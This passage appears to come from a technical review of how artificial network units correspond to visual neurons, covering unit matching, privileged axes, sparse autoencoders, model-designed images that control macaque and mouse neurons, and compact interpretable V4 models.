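score = the highest value of (1/N) Σ corr(unit i, its partner), over all possible pairings

If A and B vary independently and by the same amount, rotating their axes by 45 degrees lowers this score from 1 to 0.71, while RSA and CKA stay at 1. With 64 such units and a random rotation, a rotated unit's typical correlation with any one original unit is 1 ÷ √64, or about 0.13.

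*Convergent Learning* (2015) used this approach on two networks. It first matched each unit with its best partner in the other network, allowing several units to share a partner, and then required a different partner for each. Both methods gave the same partner for most units, especially those with high correlations. Units matched best in the first and fifth convolutional layers and worse in the layers between. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, perhaps because the networks used different numbers of units to represent the same thing.

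Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, extended the idea to the brain. They used recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, each picking up one to three neurons, in macaques viewing 2,560 greyscale images of objects. For every site, they searched each of 14 networks for the unit whose responses correlated most strongly with the site's. In the best network overall, the median correlation was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for IT. V4 sites tended to match earlier layers than IT sites did.

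Choosing the best of millions of units raises the score by luck, and the main results used the same images to choose a unit and to score it. Luck alone cannot explain correlations this high, because the best of ten million units with random outputs would reach only about 0.1 across 2,560 images. Arend and colleagues also ran a check on AlexNet with separate images for scoring, and found that their image set was large enough for the score to level off. The matching was not strictly one-to-one, and many sites often matched units from the same feature map.

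They then tested whether single units match neurons better than random directions do. They took the best layer for each area in four networks, rotated its feature maps at random ten times, and searched again. The matches were noticeably worse in both V4 and IT, so the original units in these networks do match neurons better. The result fits the rotation test in *Network Dissection*, where mixing the units made most of the nameable detectors disappear.

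Many units and neurons are nearly silent for most images and respond strongly to a few, while a random mixture of units responds a little to almost everything. Part of the original units' advantage may come from this similarity to neurons, even where the features differ. But Arend and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the eight object categories from the matched units and applied it, unchanged, to the recordings from IT. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the matched units and sites must have shared some category information.

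### Soft matching and privileged axes

Strict pairing of units requires two systems of the same size. Taking each unit's best match removes this requirement but favours large networks. If X has one unit, for edges, and Z has two, one for edges and one for colour, X's unit has a perfect match in Z. The unit in a network with only a colour unit would also have a perfect match in Z, although that network has nothing in common with X.

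Khosla and Williams fixed this with soft matching, which lets units split their matches. Each of the Nₓ units in X has a share of 1/Nₓ to give out, and each of the N_z units in Z must receive 1/N_z:

score = the highest value of Σ Pᵢⱼ × corr(xᵢ, zⱼ), over all ways P of dividing the shares

In the example, X's single unit must split its share equally between the edge unit and the colour unit. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because X matches only half of Z.

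They used the score to compare image classifiers while gradually rotating one network's axes from their original position to a random one. The match was highest at the original position and fell steadily as the axes rotated. This happened in both early and late layers, and for networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training images. If the networks had learned the same geometry along arbitrary axes, rotation would not have changed the match. Researchers call axes that recur across networks privileged.

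Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes are also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They found that with these axes, fewer neurons need to be active, later areas need less wiring, and generalisation improves under biologically realistic limits.

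*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks contain units selective for things like faces or food without any information about their importance to animals. The activation function, which works on each unit separately, is a likelier explanation for these axes than that importance. For example, if a layer's sums are (1, −1), applying the ReLU and then rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating first and then applying the ReLU gives (1.41, 0). A network therefore cannot rotate its axes before a ReLU and simply undo the rotation afterwards.

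*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's on both sides of a layer, the individual units can be forced to line up as well. In the smallest networks that can solve a hard enough task, a linear match at the final layer is sufficient, and the alignment then extends backwards one layer at a time. Ordinary vision networks are much larger than they need to be, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

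### When a unit should stand for one feature

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) approach the same question by modelling the data. They assume that a few separate properties, called latent variables, determine each image and its label, and ask when a classifier's units will recover them. If the network has at least as many units as the task has relevant dimensions, the best solution represents the properties relevant to the labels linearly, though possibly mixed together. With fewer units, the best solution usually distorts them nonlinearly.

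Zhou and Klindt add three main conditions to separate the mixture: the number of units equals the number of latent variables, activations cannot be negative, and training favours low activity. The face and house example shows why these conditions help. With the original axes, each image produces a sum of squared activations of 1. After the 45-degree turn, A needs an extra 0.71 to avoid negative values, so the face produces (1.41, 0.71) and the house (0, 0.71). Their sums of squares are 2.5 and 0.5, an average of 1.5, so lining up the units with the features keeps activity lower. Zhou and Klindt prove that, under their assumptions, the optimal solution gives each unit exactly one latent variable.

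Real networks and photographs rarely meet such conditions exactly, and Zhou and Klindt concede that a true set of sparse latent variables may not exist. They tested one consequence on real systems. If good units capture properties of the world, more interpretable units should have closer best matches in other systems. This was true for all 12 comparisons among four vision networks. For the neurons of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images, the correlations between interpretability and match quality were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31). Only 58 neurons were recorded from one animal and 110 from the other, so many may have had no counterpart among those recorded, and the test is weak evidence either way about IT.

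### Learned directions

Units are not the only axes worth trying, because superposition can store features along other directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions from recorded activations. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑz + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

Here z is the list of a layer's activations, f is a usually much longer list of feature activations, and ẑ is an attempt to rebuild z from f. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction and normally has length 1. Training minimises

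‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one image, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The earlier layer with two units and three features shows how this works. If the autoencoder has found the arrows for wheels, fur and lettering, an image of a wheel activates one feature at strength 1 and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. For an image with a wheel and fur, the activations are (0, 1) and the two features activate at 0.5 each. The rebuilt activations are (0, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35.

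Zhou and Klindt's condition for recovering features from a mixture like this is that two different combinations of a few features must never produce the same activations. The example meets this condition when one feature is active at a time, but not when two are active and strengths can be negative, because lettering at a strength of −1 would also produce (0, 1). In simulations, an unsupervised search for sparse features recovered the true ones with an average correlation of about 0.86 when only one was active at a time, and did worse as more were active together.

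An autoencoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly may still not learn the features a person would choose. Suppose a layer represents red, blue, circle and square along four perpendicular directions, and every image shows a red or blue circle or square. An autoencoder with four features could learn these four properties, and each image would then activate two of them at strength 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and each image would then activate one feature at strength 1.41, the length of the two property vectors added together. Both sets reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second has a lower penalty.

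This is also one way training runs can disagree. A common version of the method replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features. If that number is two, both sets have zero error, and the random starting weights determine which one the autoencoder learns. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe the activations correctly, but finding it is weak evidence that the network itself uses it as a separate part.

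Researchers have nonetheless found these directions useful in vision models. Mohan and colleagues used them to measure orientation tuning in transformers. Thasarathan and colleagues, cited in the study of 162 networks, trained one autoencoder jointly on several networks to find directions that they share. The 162-network study used similarity tables instead, because matching thousands of features across so many networks would first require aligning their activations.

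Marvi and colleagues compared learned sparse axes with the human brain using non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table of responses into components whose strengths and weights are all zero or more. Unlike RSA, this method gives different results when the axes are rotated. They obtained components for faces, places, bodies, text and food from fMRI responses in the ventral stream.

They then measured how often two images had the same strongest component, and compared the results between brains and networks. They included two other visual pathways, the lateral stream, which handles motion and social information, and the dorsal stream, which guides action. For AlexNet, the scores were:

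| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| RSA | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Same strongest component | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The three measures have different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. Linear prediction does not show that a network trained to recognise objects models the ventral stream better than the other two, but the component measure clearly does. Khosla and Williams found the same advantage for the ventral stream with soft matching. But when Marvi and colleagues paired the components of brains and networks one to one, the similarity was only modest in all three streams. The contrast in the last row therefore depends partly on how they built the measure. Components of fMRI data are also too coarse to show that any neuron has the same tuning.

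For single neurons, the obvious experiment is to repeat Arend and colleagues' search with a sparse autoencoder's features alongside the units and the random directions. A list of 50,000 features offers far more chances of a lucky match than a layer of 500 units, but soft matching or comparing equal numbers of candidates would correct for this.

A fair match between a neuron and a sparse autoencoder's feature might also be imperfect because the feature cannot go below zero. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes V4 neurons whose responses vary gradually along an axis, from one kind of image that excites them most to another that suppresses them most. Representing one such neuron would take two features. If the neuron's responses followed a bell curve around its resting rate, a feature that captured the excitatory half perfectly would correlate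 with the neuron at only about 0.86.

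## Images designed to control biological neurons

Predicting a neuron's responses to photographs is an easy test for a model. If most of the furry things in a collection also have faces, a weighted sum of units that detect fur will predict a face-selective neuron's responses fairly well, and new photographs from the same collection will not reveal the mistake. A harder test is to use the model to compute an image that should make a particular neuron fire more or less, then show that image to the animal.

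### The closed loop

Neuroscientists call this method a closed loop, because the first recordings determine the images used for the next ones. It usually takes two days:

1. On the first day, record a neuron's responses to hundreds or thousands of photographs.
2. Overnight, run a network on the same photographs and fit a weighted sum of its activations to the neuron, as for forward predictivity.
3. Change an image in small steps so that the predicted response rises or falls.
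4. On the second day, show the new images to the same animal and compare the recorded responses with the predictions.

The third step works like feature visualisation, with the neuron's predicted response ŷ in place of a unit's activation. If ŷ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b, the direction in which to change the pixels x is

∂ŷ/∂x = w₁ × ∂z₁/∂x + w₂ × ∂z₂/∂x + …

The image therefore depends on the fitted weights and on how the network computes each activation z from the pixels. If a weight is wrong, or a unit responds to a pattern that the neuron ignores, the computer will put the wrong pattern into the image and the neuron will not respond as predicted.

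### Three experiments from 2019

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used synthetic images to control neurons in visual area V4. They recorded from three macaques and modelled each site with activations from AlexNet, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*. Their ordinary images were 640 greyscale scenes, each with a computer-drawn object on an unrelated background. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the synthetic images, which did not look like objects, produced about 40% more activity on average than the ordinary ones.

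They also tried to activate one site strongly while keeping its neighbours quiet. This worked for most of the sites they tested, even though some had overlapping receptive fields, so the images were not just stimulating a part of the visual field that only one site responded to. The model was good enough to design images that pushed neurons beyond their usual range, but it was only about 54% accurate at predicting responses to synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for ordinary ones.

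A group at Baylor College of Medicine ran a similar loop in V1 of five mice. They trained a small convolutional network directly on the responses of over 2,000 neurons per mouse to 5,000 photographs, then computed the most exciting image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. The predicted and recorded responses to these images had an average correlation of 0.68. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, rather than the soft stripes that the usual description of V1 would suggest. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more to their own image than to the best patch of stripes. In another comparison, 114 of the 150 neurons responded more to the synthetic image than to the best match from 5,000 new photographs, cropped and adjusted to the same contrast. The difference was statistically significant for 52 of them.

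The group also fitted a linear model, whose single filter can be drawn as an image. Of 750 neurons, 569 responded more to the network's image than to this filter. Yet when both images were used as linear filters, the linear model's predicted the neurons' responses better. The image that best drives a nonlinear neuron can differ from the filter that best predicts its responses.

How an image differs from a neuron's best image also affects the response. In their later work on mouse V1, Ding and colleagues altered each neuron's best image in random directions. Pixel by pixel, the altered images were closer to the best image than the digital twin's varied images were, but they produced only 55% as much response.

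Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, created images to activate neurons in macaque visual cortex without using a model of the neurons. They combined a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into an image, with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of these lists. The monkey views the resulting images, and the algorithm keeps the lists whose images made the neuron fire most, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats the process. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of photographs did, and a new image's similarity to the evolved images helped predict the neuron's response. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the algorithm on artificial units, which allowed far more trials than an animal could complete.

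This method avoids errors in a model of the neuron, but it can only find images that the generator can make. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a way to examine this limit by running two searches for the same neuron at once. One uses a generator of object-like images and the other a generator better suited to textures, and the monkey sees images from both in random order.

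### Lowering a response and hiding the change

The same calculation can find an image that should make a neuron fire less. A neuron that is almost silent at rest cannot fire much less, but many neurons in V1 and V4 fire steadily even while a monkey looks at a grey screen. For these neurons, researchers have used digital twins to compute both the most and the least exciting images. A simulated simple cell's least exciting image has the same stripes as its most exciting one, with light and dark swapped. For recorded V1 neurons, the two images also differed in orientation, stripe width or texture, which the classic models of simple and complex cells do not explain.

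Most images from these experiments look nothing like ordinary scenes. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, instead changed photographs in ways that were nearly invisible to people. They aimed to raise activity at chosen IT sites in macaques without changing activity at the other recorded sites.

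They treated the responses of all the recorded sites as one point in space and chose a direction u, of length 1, in which to move it. If Δ is the change that the altered photograph produces, it splits into two parts:

intended effect = Δ·u

side effects = Δ − (Δ·u)u

Suppose only the first of three sites is a target, so u = (1, 0, 0), and the activity changes by (3, 0.4, −0.3). The intended effect is 3, and the side effects are (0, 0.4, −0.3), with a length of 0.5. The study measured activity changes in units of σ, which reflects how much responses normally vary between images.

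In one experiment, Gaziv and colleagues altered 50 photographs for each of three target sites among seven. The figures are spikes per second, and each site pools the spikes of several neurons:

| Target site | Range for the original photographs | Average for the altered ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

The third average is within the site's natural range, but it means that a typical altered photograph affected the site almost as much as the best original did. The other six sites usually changed little.

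Four further experiments each used ten sites and targeted directions that involved several sites at once. The intended effect averaged 2.7σ, about two and a half times the measure of side effects for single images. When the researchers averaged the changes over images first, the ratio rose to nearly five because the side effects partly cancelled out. The model overestimated the size and precision of the changes, though it ranked the directions by difficulty fairly well. Early attempts to lower activity had weaker effects, so the main experiments only raised it.

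The alteration has to be tailored to each photograph. When the researchers looked for a single pattern to add to every photograph, the model predicted that it would have no effect on average. They also tested sequences of crops from smartphone photographs, showing each crop for about 180 milliseconds to imitate how eyes move around a scene. When they targeted 11 patterns of activity, one for each column of the MIT logo, they could make out the letters in the averaged recordings.

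This control is impressive, but side effects were measured only at the recorded sites. IT contains millions of other neurons, and the activity of some of them probably changed too.

### Two networks, one score

If controlling neurons is a stricter test than predicting them, it should separate networks with the same predictive score. Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard (2025) tested this in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, using a standard ResNet-50 and a robust version trained to resist deceptive image changes. They recorded from face patches, regions of IT where many neurons prefer faces, in two macaques, and fitted both networks to each recording site's responses to 800 photographs. The two networks had nearly identical prediction scores on new photographs for many sites.

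To make the test images, they used a variant of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for artificial units. In simplified form, the computer looks for

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the starting photograph, a(x) is the response to increase and h(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer. The second term keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. The choice of layer matters. Penalising differences between pixels tends to leave faint patterns spread across the whole image, and using a very late layer produces distortions. An early layer concentrates the changes on the parts of the photograph that matter to the response.

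For the experiment, Prince and colleagues chose ten photographs as seeds and the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each site, network and seed, they made a series of 11 images whose predicted responses went up in steps, from below the seed's response to above it. That is 110 images per site from each network. They showed them to the monkey the next day and correlated the recorded responses with the predicted levels. The table gives the average correlation and its standard deviation over the five sites:

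| | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 ± 0.116 | 0.855 ± 0.055 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 ± 0.189 | 0.711 ± 0.123 |

Images from the robust network controlled neurons in both monkeys much better than images from the standard network. To the researchers, the robust network seemed to have mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one had changed local textures such as hair and fur.

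A correlation measures whether the responses rise in step with the predictions, not how much they rise. A site whose firing rate rose by exactly a tenth of the predicted amount at every step would still have a correlation of 1. The table is therefore evidence of orderly control, but a site with a high correlation could still miss every target.

The group also made images on which the two networks disagreed, a technique other researchers use to compare networks with people's judgements. The standard network predicted strong firing and the robust one weak firing for some images, and the reverse for others. In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (Wang, 2025), the neurons' responses matched the robust network's predictions in both cases, with firing falling for the first kind of image and rising for the second. Wang concludes that the two networks share the features that predict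 responses to photographs, and that those found only in the standard network are more often spurious.

*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, published by the Kempner Institute in October 2026, reports a larger comparison by the same group. The researchers designed images to produce 11 firing rates, some of them far beyond a neuron's natural range. Leading networks that had seemed equally good at prediction again differed in how well they controlled neurons. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes an earlier stage of this work with five macaques and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. The researchers recorded from V3, V4 and the front part of IT, and used about 1,000 photographs to fit each network.

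All the networks except AlexNet had similar accuracy on new photographs, but their synthetic images looked very different. Images from the robust ResNet and the robust vision transformer consistently moved firing rates as intended, with correlations above 0.8 on some channels. These images altered shapes more, while those from the other networks altered textures more. Since the advantage appeared in two quite different architectures, it probably comes from the training.

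### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) try to explain three findings from the group's comparisons. Networks that predicted neurons' responses well could not always control those neurons. The networks that failed at control tended to add fine detail to images that had little effect on the neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images from other networks would control the neurons.

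Their explanation treats the neuron's response as a weighted sum of features. A wrong weight does little harm to predictions for natural images if its feature hardly varies between photographs, because each prediction depends on the weights multiplied by the features. The error matters more for control, because the computer uses the weights themselves to choose the direction in which to change the image.

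A small example with invented numbers shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose that a neuron responds only to a contour feature, which has a variance of 1 over photographs. A fine-texture feature varies independently, with a variance of only 0.01. Model A has the correct weights, and model B wrongly adds a weight of 2 on texture. To raise its prediction by 5 with the smallest total change to the features, each model makes a change of 5w ÷ ‖w‖²:

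| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on contour and texture | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Correlation with the neuron on photographs | 1 | 0.98 |
| Change to the image | contour +5 | contour +1, texture +2 |
| Predicted rise | 5 | 5 |
| Actual rise | 5 | 1 |

The models are almost impossible to tell apart on photographs, but B's image has only a fifth of the predicted effect. It also shifts the texture feature by 20 of that feature's usual standard deviations, so it probably looks unnatural. Yet B perfectly predicts the effect of A's image, where only the contour has changed. This reproduces the third finding.

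Without noise, B's images would still raise the response in perfect order, and the correlation over 11 steps would be 1. With noise, a smaller rise is harder to detect. If the standard deviation of the noise is 0.6 times that of A's noise-free responses across all 11 steps, the expected correlations are about 0.86 for A and 0.32 for B.

Ordinary regression can easily produce weights like B's. For a feature with variance v, n photographs and noise of variance s², the typical error in a fitted weight is

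error = √(s² ÷ nv)

With 1,000 photographs and s² = 1, this is about 0.03 for the contour and 0.32 for the texture. Errors of 0.32 on forty independent texture features have the same combined length as B's single weight of 2, and they worsen prediction by the same small amount. A layer with thousands of activations may contain many more than forty such features.

Ridge regression should help, because its penalty shrinks poorly determined weights the most. But researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by testing predictions on held-out photographs, where the errors that ruin control barely show up. Training networks to be robust may also help, because it should leave fewer features that fine detail can push to extreme values.

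Wang and colleagues' framework is linear and much simpler than a real network. It also came after the findings it explains, so explaining them is only moderate evidence for it. A better test would check its predictions of when control will fail, which depend on the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the neuron. For instance, experimenters could fit the same network to 200 photographs and then to 2,000, and see whether control improves as much as the framework predicts.

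An fMRI study in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* used a model of brain responses to guide an image generator towards images for particular brain areas. In 12 people whose data had not been used to make the images, the target areas responded more selectively to these images than to photographs. Such images are useful for learning what an area responds to most. But a generator trained on photographs tends to keep its images natural, so the model's bad weights on unnatural details have little effect and can go unnoticed. Prince and colleagues avoided generators for this reason, wanting the images to depend only on the model under test.

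### Reading a preference from a synthetic image

The difference between prediction and control also affects how to interpret a synthetic image, because the most striking part of the image may be one that the neuron ignores. If model B's image shows a faint contour covered in fine texture, and the neuron responds only to the contour, someone looking at the image would naturally conclude that the neuron detects texture. A strong response to the whole image would not fully establish which part drives the neuron, so the experimenter would also need to remove the texture and the contour separately and record again.

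An artificial unit doesn't need a fitted model, which could be wrong, because the computer can calculate the effect of every pixel exactly. The image can still mislead us about what the unit usually does. Suppose a unit computes contour + 2 × texture, with the variances above. The contour then accounts for 96% of the variation in its activation over photographs. But the most efficient way to activate the unit changes the texture twice as much as the contour, so its feature visualisation would suggest a texture detector.

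Starting from a photograph reduces this problem, but the result can mislead viewers about what the network detected in the original. In one example from *Feature Accentuation*, a photograph of an iguana is altered to activate a network's output for "school bus". The altered image contains bus-like features, so a viewer might think the network had detected something like a bus in the original, although the iguana had strongly suppressed that output. The paper therefore recommends showing the changes only in areas that contributed to the original response.

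### A few sites and a fraction of a second

The two ResNets were compared directly at only ten sites in two monkeys, all in face patches and all chosen for their reliability. Face contours may matter more there than elsewhere, which would favour a network that alters contours. Some V4 neurons prefer textures, and a texture-based network might control them better. The recordings from V3 and V4 make it less likely that the robust networks' advantage is confined to faces, but they also concentrate on the most reliable channels. Leaving out noisy sites is reasonable because they are harder to control even with a perfect model, but the results may not hold for a typical neuron.

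Most of these experiments in monkeys also present images in quick succession while the animal keeps its eyes still. In the study with two generators, each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. An image could produce the right average with the wrong timing, and Anthes and colleagues' recordings suggest that timing carries much information about an object's category. Controlling the average is much easier than controlling the whole response, and a network that gives one activation per image can't be used to target more than the average.

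## Models of single neurons small enough to read

A network can predict a neuron's responses, and even help to control them, without anyone knowing how it arrives at its predictions. Digital twins often have this problem. Researchers can test millions of images on a twin, far more than they could show an animal, but its weights are usually as hard to read as those of any other large network. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," says Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

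The simplest readable model of a neuron, the linear-nonlinear model, applies one filter, such as the three-by-three edge detector, followed by a rule such as ReLU. Models like this work fairly well for neurons in the retina and V1 but fail in V4 and IT. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) looked for models more complex than a single filter but still small enough to read. They built a network of 60 million parameters that predicted V4 responses, then compressed it into a separate model for each neuron, 5,000 times smaller. Each model has about 12,000 parameters, few enough to draw all its filters in one diagram.

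### A large model first

Benjamin Cowley told Michigan Public (2026) that the aim was to compress "big clunky models", but his team first had to build one. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes how they implanted electrodes in V4 of three macaques, showed each image for 100 milliseconds, and counted spikes in a window of the same length. The training data for this model came from 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images.

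The large model first passes an image through the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 that was trained to recognise objects and whose weights stay fixed. The resulting activations then go to an ensemble of smaller convolutional networks that start from different random weights. Each network fits different chance patterns in the training data, so averaging their outputs cancels much of the error. A separate weighted sum for each neuron produces the final prediction.

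The ensemble also helped choose images for later sessions. Suppose its networks all predict about 20 spikes for one photograph, but their predictions for another range from 5 to 50. Recording the response to the second photograph is more informative, because it will show that some of the networks are wrong. Cowley and colleagues searched 500,000 photographs for those on which the networks disagreed most. They also used "gaudy" images, in which each colour channel of each pixel is either fully on or fully off, leaving only eight colours. Training on these chosen images gave better predictions than training on random photographs.

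Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team work, says the large model is almost as hard to understand as the brain. The team used two standard methods to make it smaller.

The first, distillation, trains a small network to imitate a large one. Cowley and colleagues ran the ensemble on 12 million photographs and recorded its prediction for one neuron. They then trained a network with five layers of 100 filters to give the same outputs. In simplified form, training minimises

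Σ (small network's output − ensemble's prediction)²

where the sum runs over the photographs. When they trained the same small network directly on the recordings, its median score was only 0.11, because a few thousand noisy responses are too few to determine its weights. The ensemble can supply as many noise-free examples as anyone wants, although they include its mistakes.

The second method, pruning, removes the filters that contribute least to the output and retrains the rest. Cowley and colleagues repeated this until prediction had fallen by 5% compared with the ensemble. The median compact model had 164 filters left, while the ensemble had about 150,000. The preprint gives these median scores on new images from sessions that the researchers had kept out of the ensemble's training:

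| Model | Score | Size relative to a compact model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a weighted sum | 0.45 | about 500 |
| Ensemble | 0.60 | about 5,000 |
| Compact model | 0.55 | 1 |

These scores are shares of the explainable variance, but the noise correction differs from the split-half method, which Cowley and colleagues consider too generous to models:

score = (E − N) ÷ (T − (M − 1)N)

T is the total variation in a neuron's average responses to M images, measured as a sum of squares, and E is the part that the predictions account for. N is the noise variance that remains after averaging over repeats. With M = 1,001, T = 1,000, E = 330.4 and N = 0.4, the score is 330 ÷ 600 = 0.55. Without the noise correction, it would be 0.33. Other studies correct for noise differently, so their scores are not directly comparable with these.

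The ensemble predicts better than ResNet-50 partly because it also learned from tens of thousands of V4 recordings, while ResNet-50 was adapted to V4 only through a weighted sum. The more important result is that a compact model with a tiny fraction of ResNet-50's parameters also outperforms it. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the usual models are needlessly large. That seems right for predicting one neuron, but the large model was needed to find the small one, and 12,000 parameters are unlikely to be enough to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

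Other work suggests that models of visual neurons can be small. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, had already proposed compressing convolutional models of V4 because hundreds of filters per neuron were too many to interpret. Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025), in *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, compressed AlexNet-based models of fMRI responses from six people watching films. Compression did not significantly change accuracy, and it gave a more stable picture of which patterns each voxel preferred. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that networks with fewer than 12 layers predicted mouse visual cortex as well as much deeper ones did. The published version of the V4 study also reports strong compression for V1 and IT.

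### Shared beginnings

The compact models each kept many filters in their first three layers and few in their last two. The early filters were similar across models, but the outputs were only weakly correlated, with an average squared correlation of 0.11. Cowley and colleagues call the narrowing after the third layer the consolidation step, and propose that it determines what each V4 neuron responds to most strongly.

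To test this, they trained a single model in which all the neurons shared the first three layers and only the later layers differed. With just ten filters in each shared layer, the model predicted responses better than ResNet-50 did, and the improvement began to level off at around 50 filters per layer. Shared filters with fixed random weights did worse, so it matters which filters the early layers contain.

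This result is useful because someone who has understood the early filters can reuse that work for every neuron. However, part of the pattern may come from the ensemble, whose networks process images in the same way for all neurons until the final weighted sum. Small networks trained to imitate such a model might share their early processing even if the circuits in the brain do not.

### How the dot detector works

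Cowley and colleagues examined one compact model in detail. It responds most to three or four small dots towards the right of the image. They found no filters in the model with a positive centre and a negative surround, although such a filter would be the obvious way to detect a dot.

They used ablation to find the step that produces the preference for small dots. After removing a filter, they plotted the model's output against the dot's radius and used the curve to give the filter an index. An index of 0 means the preference remained intact, and an index of 1 means the model then responded equally to dots of every size. One filter in the fourth layer had an index close to 1. Almost every filter in the first three layers was below 0.5, so the preference had to come from how the fourth-layer filter combines third-layer filters.

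To find the combination, they removed third-layer filters one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal had the least effect. The model still preferred small dots after they had removed 40 of the 54 filters. Only about ten filters made a strong contribution.

This procedure needs at most 54 + 53 + … + 1 = 1,485 tests, while testing every combination of 54 filters would take 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion. However, if two filters have the same effect, the procedure removes one of them early, because the other still provides that effect, and the other then becomes essential. So the ten filters are enough to produce the preference, but a different set might have been enough too.

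Cowley and colleagues then examined six of these filters. Four each respond to the curve at a different corner of a dot, and the other two have negative weights on large edges. Each corner filter is active slightly inside the curve it detects, so the four are active at the same place on a small dot and further apart on a large one. The model adds the six outputs at each position, applies a ReLU, and later sums over positions.

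Here is a simplified version with invented numbers and a bias of −0.5 at every position:

| Dot | Corner activity | Inhibition where the activity falls | Sum with bias | Total after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 × 0.2 at one position | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Small | 4 × 1 at one position | −0.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Large | 1 at each of four positions | −1 at each | −0.5 at each | 0 |

The corner filters produce a total of 4 for both the small dot and the large one. The overlap matters only because the ReLU comes before the sum over positions. With the bias but no inhibition, the small dot would give 3.5 and the large one 4 × 0.5 = 2. The inhibition then removes the rest of the response to the large dot, although in the actual model a large dot still produces a little activity.

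The preference for several dots comes mostly from the fourth-layer filter. Its largest weights lie around its edge, so it favours dots with some space between them.

This explanation is like the one for InceptionV1's curve detectors, but it is for a model of a biological neuron. It leaves a similar gap, since six filters explain the response to a dot's size but the model has 48 others in that layer alone. Cowley and colleagues suggest that some of these remove background textures or suppress features other than dots, which would matter more for photographs than for drawn dots.

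### From the model to the neuron

The models would be of little interest if real neurons did not share their preferences. To find out, Cowley and colleagues ran a closed loop, in which compact models trained on earlier sessions supplied the images for later ones. The table gives the average change in firing rate, compared with random photographs for the first two rows and with the unaltered photographs for the last two:

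| Image | Change in response |
|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs | +137% |
| Synthetic image that maximises the model's output | +153% |
| Photograph slightly altered to raise the output | +84% |
| Photograph slightly altered to lower the output | −33% |

The first two rows come from 78 neurons in two monkeys. The models had predicted that the synthetic images would do much better than the best photographs, but the two often did about equally well. So the models overestimated the effect of unnatural images, as do other networks used for closed-loop experiments. The altered photographs are a stricter test, because their pixels differed from the originals by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are countless ways to change a photograph that little, and the changes found using the models both raised and lowered the responses. Cowley and colleagues also used drawn dots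 to confirm that some real V4 neurons behave like dot detectors.

These tests are good evidence that the compact models capture what the neurons respond to, but much weaker evidence about how the neurons compute their responses. Different circuits can produce the same responses, just as they can produce the same tuning curves.

In fact the obvious design that Cowley and colleagues did not find would do much of the job. Take a row of three weights, −1, +2 and −1, and let 1 stand for a bright position and 0 for a dark one:

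| Image | Brightness | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Small dot | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Large dot | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Ring with a dark middle | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

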